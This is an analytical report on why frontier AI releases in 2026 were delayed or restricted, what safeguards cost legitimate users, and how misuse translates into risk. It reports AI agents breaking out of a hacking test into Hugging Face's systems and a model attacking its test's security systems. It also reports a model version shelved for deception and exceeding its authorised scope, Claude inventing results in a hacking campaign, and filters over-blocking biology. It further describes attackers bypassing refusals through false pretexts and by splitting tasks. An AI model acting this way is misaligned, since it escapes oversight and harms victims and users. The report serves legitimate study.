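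OpenAI complied but objected to making this the "long-term default", arguing that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. However, some defenders may have benefited from it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards.

#### What OpenAI did with the extra time

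Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the wider launch. It had already used more than 700,000 hours on A100-class chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running 1,000 such chips for about a month. OpenAI said it would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try to block it, and test it again. In launch text that Tabbit reposted, the company confirmed that humans had tested the model alongside the automated system.

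The automated search found universal jailbreaks. OpenAI mentioned this two months later, when it listed better protection against them among its improvements for GPT-5.6. The jailbreaks probably led to better safeguards without causing the delay. Altman had wanted an open launch on 26 June, so OpenAI evidently considered the model ready before the last two weeks of human testing. A serious new jailbreak could have prolonged the delay, since the government supported a wider launch only if the extra testing raised no concerns. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the wider launch.

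### GPT-6 Astra: two reasons for caution

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release over several weeks, though it did not say when it had hoped to launch. It delayed them partly to keep the model under control and partly to stop people from misusing it.

On 7 August, when it could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it met new security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited network access and better encryption of the model's weights. These measures make it harder to steal the model and harder for the model to break out of a test, but they don't stop a customer who has found a jailbreak.

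OpenAI had experienced the second danger in July, when AI agents it was running through a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. It delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

Meanwhile, further tests persuaded OpenAI that Astra was Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra also built a complete attack that ran commands on the computer when a hardened browser opened a file. Sol had failed to produce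 anything like this two months earlier.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September. The public version refused advanced cyber requests, but a small group of testers could use the model's advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue.

#### What OpenAI changed before release

OpenAI trained Astra to withstand jailbreaks better. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers and monitoring have to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse, roughly one in 12. OpenAI also retested the jailbreaks it had found in earlier rounds to make sure they no longer worked.

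OpenAI tested the model's own conduct with scenarios based on the July incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but the tests were simulations, and OpenAI had designed them around a failure it already knew about.

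OpenAI limited Astra's cyber use because a bypass would be dangerous, and it did not need to find a working jailbreak to justify the limits. The August pauses are better explained by the risk that the model would do damage without any malicious user.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved for its own conduct

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it after internal safety tests. The reported problems were deception and a failure to stay reliably within what the model was authorised to do.

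Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its best model so far at staying within its authorised scope. Progress on this problem evidently did not carry over reliably from one version to the next.

OpenAI did not shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because of user jailbreaks, and better safeguards against them would not have solved the problem. A classifier that blocks requests for malware does not help when an honest customer asks for routine work and the model exceeds its instructions. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's earlier statement in *Path to Astra* that its monitors cannot replace good behaviour by the model.

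OpenAI did release a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol but the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with GPT-6.1 Astra never having been released to the public.

### Meta and Google

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, which could mean jailbreaks, theft of the model or the model's own behaviour. The Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported the remark in the context of a debate about whether the whole industry should slow down. Zuckerberg implied that it did not need to, and a voluntary delay by Meta helped his case, though his account of the delay may still be true.

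Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted who could use it at first. The public had not yet been able to attack the model, so a jailbreak found by ordinary users cannot explain the restriction. Possible reasons include a failure in Google's own tests, a wish to let defenders use the model first, and limited computing capacity, which is a common reason for gradual launches.

### The releases of November 2026

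By November, developers were releasing very capable models with restrictions already in place. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November to paying ChatGPT users and through its API, even though it rated both Critical in cybersecurity. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reports that the safeguards restrict some high-risk cyber requests and that OpenAI plans to support approved defensive research through Daybreak. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring for unauthorised actions by the models.

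According to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model with a High rating for AI self-improvement. That rating does not require limits on ordinary customers.

OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers, and Anthropic did the same with Mythos 5.2. The developers planned these limits from the start, so the launches were narrowed but not delayed. In August, OpenAI had paused work on Astra because the model might be rated Critical. Three months later, the company sold two models rated Critical on the day it announced them.

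### How voluntary is government testing?

The administration has four ways to influence a release, and only export controls are legally binding.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Binding? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, before release | No | The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research |
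| Framework under the June order | Early government access to models with advanced hacking abilities | No | Finished in August, still unpublished in mid-October |
| White House accord with AI companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | No | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Export controls | Access by people abroad and foreign nationals | Yes | Lifted for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the government could impose them again |

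The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. The testing metrics were also secret, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The hacking tests have to stay private to remain useful, but the reason for keeping the rules for companies secret is less clear.

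*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted on 13 October that the public still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A complete ban on sharing seems unlikely, since the UK's AI Security Institute later tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the cyber guardrails in its public version.

CAISI, now CAISSI, is in a weak position to do the testing. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Independent en Español, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, and the successor resigned a few months later. Two unnamed former officials said that a White House office had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear that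 politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and attention.

The accord is mainly about what companies do internally. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials on 3 December to set dates. They agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so they address the kind of problem OpenAI had at Hugging Face more directly than they address jailbreaks by customers.

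#### The charge of hidden licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, calls the government's framework "voluntary" in name only. In its view, the export controls on Anthropic showed other developers what could happen if they refused a request. Adam Conner wrote both this analysis and the October article cited above, so the two are not independent. But people with different politics have reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described it as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

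The argument fits GPT-5.6 well. OpenAI wanted an open launch, officials asked for a restricted one, and the company waited for their approval two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models offline. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 suspension, so fear of the same treatment was not the only reason it cooperated.

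The evidence is weaker for later models. OpenAI said it delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its own framework. It planned to have government agencies test the model but described no request from them to hold it back. Because the rules are secret, it is hard to know whether officials have stopped making such requests or companies have started to anticipate what officials want.

The Center thinks the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants Congress to require disclosure and let the courts review such decisions. A developer could then find out why officials had stopped its release and challenge the decision.

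### The cases sorted by cause

The table gives the main cause of each delay, restriction or withdrawal. GPT-6 Astra appears twice because OpenAI paused its development and limited its release for different reasons.

| Main cause | Release | Who decided | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bypass already found | Fable 5, along with Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Launched 9 June 2026, offline 12 June; Fable 5 returned 1 July | Strong that the bypass was the official reason, weak that it was the only one |
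| Fear of what a bypass would release | OpenAI's open-weight model | OpenAI | Planned for mid-July 2025, released 5 August | Moderate: a brief public explanation and later tests that fit it |
| | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Announced 7 April 2026 for selected partners only | Strong: Anthropic said it lacked safeguards it trusted |
| | GPT-6 Astra, limits on cyber use | OpenAI | Released 3 September 2026 with advanced cyber abilities withheld | Strong: OpenAI explained the risk and published test results |
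| | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, limits on cyber use | OpenAI | Released 17 November 2026 with some requests blocked | Moderate: the limits match the Critical rating |
| A fault in the model's own conduct | GPT-6 Astra, pauses in development | OpenAI | Some training and internal work paused in summer 2026 | Strong for the training pause, moderate for the August one, which also guarded against theft |
| | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Planned for October 2026, shelved in September | Moderate: press reports of internal tests |
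| A government request | GPT-5.6 | White House offices asked, OpenAI agreed | Planned for 26 June 2026, public on 9 July | Strong for the request, moderate for the reason |
| Unclear | Muse | Meta | Delayed by September 2026 | Weak: a general remark by Zuckerberg |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Announced 30 September 2026 with restricted access | Weak: several explanations fit |

Fable 5 is the only case in the bypass category, and it also belongs partly under government action, because Anthropic would have kept the model online. No developer in the table is known to have voluntarily delayed a launch because testers found a particular jailbreak.

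Developers find jailbreaks before launch but usually release the model anyway. Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing that the UK institute had found a fairly broad jailbreak. OpenAI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, strengthened its safeguards and still wanted to launch on 26 June. Both companies combine several safeguards, so a single failure is not necessarily a reason to delay release.

The public record probably misses some delays of this kind. A developer that finds a serious jailbreak before announcing a launch date can spend another month fixing it without anyone outside the company knowing that the model is late.

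## What do the safeguards cost legitimate users, and how have developers adjusted them?

A developer can avoid delaying a model by launching it with a filter that blocks far too much, but honest users then have legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic did this for biology with Fable 5. By its own count, it has since removed most of the biology blocks, but virologists, drug developers and penetration testers still need special permission to use the model's full abilities for their work.

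### Who runs into the filters

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its filter sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. This affected doctors, students revising for exams and patients trying to understand a lab result, as well as people who work with dangerous viruses. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke. Even after Anthropic loosened the filter in August, one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users' sessions also stopped mid-task, which is worse than a weaker answer for someone who has left the model to work alone for an hour.

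The most serious reported case involves the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to Digital Trends, a technology site, a Wall Street Journal investigation found that Claude's restrictions had interfered with CDC researchers' work on a pathogen during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection usually caught from rodents. *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that the outbreak had struck a cruise ship by early May. That was a month before Fable 5's release, so the researchers were probably using an earlier Claude model. If so, even Anthropic's older and much narrower filters could block people with an urgent and legitimate need.

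It is unclear how much harm the restrictions did, because Digital Trends does not name the model or describe any effect on patients. Outside experts were also already criticising the CDC for being absent from the response.

Security staff have complained too, as Katie Moussouris did when Fable 5 returned in July with a classifier that also blocked some routine coding.

Only some of these blocks are mistakes by the developer's own standards. Blocking a programmer who is fixing an ordinary bug is a false alarm, and a better classifier would prevent it. But Anthropic's rules call for blocking a penetration tester who wants a working exploit, even if the tester is as honest as the programmer, so a more accurate classifier would block that request more reliably. Penetration testers and virologists need different rules or special permission.

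### What a blocked user loses

Scientists as a whole now lose little from being switched to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% with its safeguards on in Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests how well a model carries out scientific research tasks on its own. Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scores 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervene.

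The loss is larger than average in a few kinds of research. Anthropic also tested the models on designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common step in developing a drug. It lists a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, so on this test, a protein designer with permission to use Opus without safeguards loses very little by not having Mythos.

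Fallback can also distort research results. Suppose a scientist asks Fable to grade the evidence in 1,000 papers, and the classifier sends the 80 papers about toxins to Opus 5. If Opus grades more generously, research on toxins will look stronger than it is. The AI vendor IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and every fallback, and to repeat important analyses. Keeping records is more useful than repeating the analysis, because the same papers would probably trigger the classifier again.

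### The August update for biology

In its August announcement, Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. Releasing the model without waiting was reasonable, because most users rarely ask about biology and got a better model sooner, while biologists could keep using the Opus models they already had.

Dual-use research makes it difficult to build a precise filter. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. Captopril, a blood pressure drug, was developed by isolating components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A classifier could flag a description of either project as dangerous, and Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as this kind of research.

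Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution. It described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then created new training data and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, it reported that this had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

The change mainly helped students and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic also expected Fable 5 to give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. It continued to send requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

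Anthropic has since loosened the filters again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks and 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, as well as penetration testing and exploit writing.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, had 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This figure probably counts the August reduction again, measured from Fable 5's launch, rather than a second reduction of the same size. If so, and if users kept asking the same questions, about 15 of every 100 biology blocks at launch remained after August and about 9 remained in November. Professionals presumably account for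 a growing share of the remaining blocks, because Anthropic has removed blocks mostly from other people's questions.

#### How Anthropic checked the new classifier

A developer can reduce false alarms by training a classifier to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, or by letting more requests through. Either change could produce an 85% drop in fallbacks. To tell which one did, readers also need to know how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers miss.

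Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. It gave no miss rate for either version, no number of test requests and no results from people trying to jailbreak the new one. "Generally trigger" would be accurate even if the new classifier missed twice as many harmful requests as the old one, for example 2% instead of 1%.

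Anthropic could have published a miss rate without helping attackers much, since they can't tell from a single percentage which requests get through. OpenAI published such figures for GPT-5.6.

Anthropic's diagram suggests both that the classifier became better at separating harmless requests from dual-use ones and that the safety margin shrank, leaving less protection against weak jailbreaks. In November, Anthropic said that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as Fable 5.1's, but that comparison starts after the August change, so it does not show what effect the change had.

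### Special access for life scientists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professional biologists Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. This is more cautious than the plan The Decoder reported in June, which would have removed the biology and chemistry safeguards. IntuitionLabs described the programme as invitation-only after the September release of Fable 5.1, but by November life scientists could apply.

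Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (August 2026) offers 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions for a year. But a subscription does not lift the safeguards, so a virologist could get free access to Anthropic's public models and still be unable to use the strongest one for virology.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, for selected institutions with service agreements. Before granting access, the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and what its researchers intend to do. Approved researchers can then get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, though the models still block some requests. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

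Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Google DeepMind will also look to provide trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science models through its work with the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The British government is putting £100 million into the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

#### What vetting can establish

A developer can check that a laboratory exists, employs the applicant and controls who handles dangerous material, but these checks don't show what the applicant intends to do. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and someone in that job would pass most such checks.

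Anthropic may have seen a version of this problem among its own users. According to Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments*, the company revealed in September that it had flagged and stopped multiple scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, which carries a Reuters report, is more cautious, saying that Anthropic found examples where its systems "could have been used toward" developing weapons and that the claim met some scepticism.

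If the scientists were trying to make weapons, professional expertise is a poor sign of good intentions. If they were instead doing ordinary dual-use research that looked suspicious, Anthropic's monitoring stopped innocent people, and a vetted scientist could be stopped too. Either way, a developer has to keep monitoring users after approving them.

Vetting is still useful because it attaches a name and an employer to a request. If a vaccine laboratory's account suddenly asks about an unrelated toxin, the developer can call the laboratory's biosafety officer. A named user also has a career to lose, which should deter some people who would misuse an anonymous account.

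The main drawback of vetting is that it favours large institutions. OpenAI's requirement of a service agreement probably excludes most students and independent researchers, as well as many small laboratories in poorer countries. Vetting also takes time. The CDC would presumably qualify for either company's programme, but an agency that applies only after an outbreak begins will be delayed when speed matters most. Developers could avoid this by approving public health agencies in advance.

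### How developers hear about mistakes

Developers loosen their filters partly because customers complain. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists safeguards, price and data retention among the subjects of customer feedback that the new model was meant to address. Such complaints are useful but one-sided. A doctor notices immediately when a filter blocks her question and has every reason to object, but someone whose dangerous request gets through has no reason to report it. A developer that relied on complaints alone would gradually make its safeguards too weak.

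Developers also run programmes that invite people to report bypasses, which help show where safeguards are too weak. Anthropic takes reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, and since the June suspension a team has monitored its reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI has run bounties specifically for biology since 2025. In the one for ChatGPT agent, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry safety questions. It accepted only people it had vetted and required them to keep their findings confidential.

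Confidentiality is sensible because a working biology jailbreak would be dangerous if made public, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether nobody found a jailbreak or somebody found one and OpenAI fixed it. The top prize is for a single technique that works on every question, so the contest is a better test for universal jailbreaks than for narrow ones.

Few results from after launch have been published. Useful data for a programme that stays open would include how many reports were valid, how long each repair took and whether the repair also stopped variations of the technique. The best documented repair is the classifier for the technique that Amazon found, but Amazon reported it directly, so the case doesn't show how well the public channels work.

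Round-the-clock monitoring shortens only the first part of this process. A team can read a report and begin testing it at any hour, but Anthropic still has to train a new classifier and check that it does not block too much. If Anthropic rushes that check, the new classifier may stop more harmful requests but also block more legitimate ones.

### Too strict and too loose

The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude's restrictions hindered the CDC's researchers, but also that Cisco's testers got past its safeguards within a few turns of conversation. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be completely safe from a sufficiently persistent user.

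OpenAI's more permissive approach has also caused problems. Its executives were reluctant to have ChatGPT refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug researchers rely on it. After an upgrade in summer 2025, hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. Experts who later examined some of the conversations reportedly judged part of the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts involved. Many of these users may only have been curious, but if OpenAI learned this at all, it was after ChatGPT had answered them.

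A single classifier can both block legitimate users and miss attackers. The simplest reason is that it gives some harmless requests a higher danger score than some harmful ones, so no blocking threshold can stop every harmful request without also stopping some harmless ones.

Honest users and attackers also behave differently after a refusal. In an invented example, a classifier blocks 80% of virologists' plain questions and 90% of attackers' disguised ones, but an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get an answer. A virologist who asks once and gives up has a 20% chance of getting one, while an attacker who tries 20 different disguises has about an 88% chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent. If the developer made the classifier strict enough to block 95% of disguised questions, the attacker would still succeed about 64% of the time, and virologists would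 probably get even fewer answers.

Developers can therefore address the two complaints with different measures. Banning accounts that keep rephrasing blocked requests hurts the attacker far more than the virologist who gives up. Vetting gives the virologist access without loosening the filter for everyone else, and clearer rules help the student whose question should never have been flagged. The complaints conflict directly only when an honest user and an attacker send the same words from similar-looking accounts.

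It is less certain that Fable 5's own biology classifier was too loose. The CDC's researchers had probably used an earlier model, and Cisco's results do not show which techniques would have worked against Fable 5's broader filter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in July, but it tested the filter at its strictest, before the August update. Repeating the tests on Fable 5.2 would show whether giving Anthropic's users their answers back weakened the protection.

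## How much do restrictions and bypasses change the real-world risk?

The serious misuse Anthropic has documented so far mostly involved models that anyone could buy access to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, mass data theft and weapons development. The people responsible used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos models, and it involved distillation, which means copying a model by using its answers.

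This could mean the restrictions work, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two months of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices.

### From a bypass to an attack

A bypass gives an attacker text or code, but several other steps have to succeed before anyone gets hurt. The evidence on each step is much better for hacking than for biological weapons.

| Link | Hacking | Biological weapons |
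|---|---|---|
| The output is useful | Strong evidence: attackers have used a model's exploits on live systems | Moderate: models answer hard biology questions well, but experts have reviewed few real conversations |
| The user can act on it | Strong for people with some skill | Weak: one laboratory trial of novices, with 2025 models, found no clear effect |
| The attacker has materials or targets | Strong: the targets are online | Very little public evidence |
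| The attack works | Strong: several confirmed break-ins | None of the published cases involves an attack |
| Nobody stops it in time | Mixed: developers banned accounts, often after the theft | Mixed: filters and bans stopped some work, but one operator returned within days |

An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the overall chance of harm is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting useful output, then a 10% chance of being able to act on it, a 20% chance of obtaining the materials, a 30% chance of making the attack work and a 50% chance of escaping detection. The overall chance is 0.15%. A perfect bypass raises the chance of getting useful output to 100%, which doubles the overall chance to 0.3%. If the model's help also raises the chance of being able to act on the output from 10% to 40%, the overall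 chance becomes 1.2%.

Bypassing a model's safeguards matters more as models get better at making up for a user's lack of skill. In hacking, the model can also carry out much of the attack itself.

### What hackers have done with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025).

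The group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that divided each attack among several copies of the model. People chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen login details and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

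The campaign's operators got past Claude's refusal training by claiming to be testing defences for legitimate security firms. Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because the activity was so sustained. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, so monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it.

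Security researchers outside Anthropic complained that its report contained none of the technical traces, such as server addresses or malware samples, that would let others check it. Some also doubted that the attackers could have got so much reliable work out of the model. That doubt has some support in Anthropic's own account, in which Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

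The 80% to 90% figure also measures how the group divided the work, not uplift. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, using more people and time. The group mostly used standard open-source tools.

#### The cases from 2026

Anthropic's September report gives more reason to think that AI lets small groups do more damage. The table shows four of its cases.

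| Who | How they used Claude | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, whom Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard | Automatically rebuilt their malware whenever security products detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted, and over 300,000 identity records stolen from a North African government agency |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted, and more than a dozen possible zero-days from one line of work in a single month |
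| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Looked for exposed login keys and moved through victims' systems | More than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, taken in about 34 hours |
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | Developed exploits against political parties, media and their suppliers | About 140,000 records taken, including people's political opinions |

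Anthropic's claim that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers, summarized in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, goes somewhat beyond the evidence. One of the undergraduates had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, so he was not a beginner. Nobody measured what these groups could have done without Claude, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases. The evidence is easier to check than it was in 2025, though, because Anthropic published technical traces for several cases and Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's methods in July.

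A broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 points the same way. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users stood out more for how they organised the AI's work than for their technical skill. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts used AI to build offensive tools such as malware.

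Several attackers did not need a jailbreak because they had stolen someone else's access. The hacktivist ran attacks for a month using stolen API keys. The ShinyHunters affiliates took keys from one victim and used them for about three weeks to attack others, which made the attacks look like the victim's own activity and left the victim with the bill. In another case, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying tools, but the safeguards worked less reliably when he broke the work into smaller pieces.

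Fable 5's filters would probably have blocked much of this work, but these attackers did well enough with weaker models. Restricting only the strongest model doesn't prevent crimes that weaker models are capable enough to assist.

### What people have tried in biology

The Wall Street Journal's report that hundreds of ChatGPT users asked about poisons and biological weapons shows that there is demand for this information. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's own tests had shown by 2024 that persistent questioning could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT. In 2025, employees predicted that the model might soon give meaningful help to people with fairly limited training.

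The answers that experts reportedly judged dangerously accurate are evidence that users can get hazardous information from a model, which is the first step toward real-world harm. The published accounts do not show whether any of these users had a laboratory, materials or a plan, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's bans stopped anyone dangerous.

The five biology cases in Anthropic's September report involve more capable users. All were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they reached Claude through resellers or disguised connections. Anthropic describes their work as research that could support a weapons programme, but does not claim that they intended harm. This is much milder than some press reports suggested.

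The cases also show what the filters did:

- A classifier blocked requests for help with a grant proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The scientists were using a private platform, whose developer then sent the requests that Claude refused to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped to edit the project's research papers.
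- A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on stronger models confined him or her to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical.
- Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
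- Two projects on toxins went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed the classifiers on those models to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts working on new compounds that could also become medicines.

The bird flu case is the best public evidence that a restriction reduced the help a potentially dangerous project received, but that evidence comes from Anthropic's own assessment, and the project continued. The grant proposal shows that one company's filter achieves little when a competitor's model will answer the same question.

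Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably tell what a specialist intends, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities.

### Can a novice do more with a model?

Neither company's cases include a comparison with people who had no model. Two studies from February 2026 do, and they reached very different results.

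In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77, chosen at random, had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless kind used to carry gene therapies. Participants had no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

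The main test was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

That does not mean the models were useless. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results leaned in favour of AI:

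- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. That gap just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.
- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

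The models frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because video shows cell handling better than text does.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on work they could do at a computer. They answered difficult biology questions or wrote programs, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. The paper describes those with access as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

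Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, so the result does not show that a novice with a chatbot can replace a virologist. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices sometimes rejected correct answers.

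#### What the participants said about safeguards

According to the paper's summary, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The claim in the results section is weaker, that these participants gave "no indication of difficulty". A participant who never mentioned a safeguard may have got past it easily or never encountered it. The researchers got such figures by using AI systems to analyse what participants wrote.

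Many participants probably never set off a safeguard, because the filters of mid-2025 covered a narrow set of weapons questions and most of these tests involved biology that is also useful in ordinary research. The result is good evidence that the safeguards of that time did not block dual-use biology, but much weaker evidence that novices could get past a filter that covered their questions. It also predates the broad filters on Fable 5.

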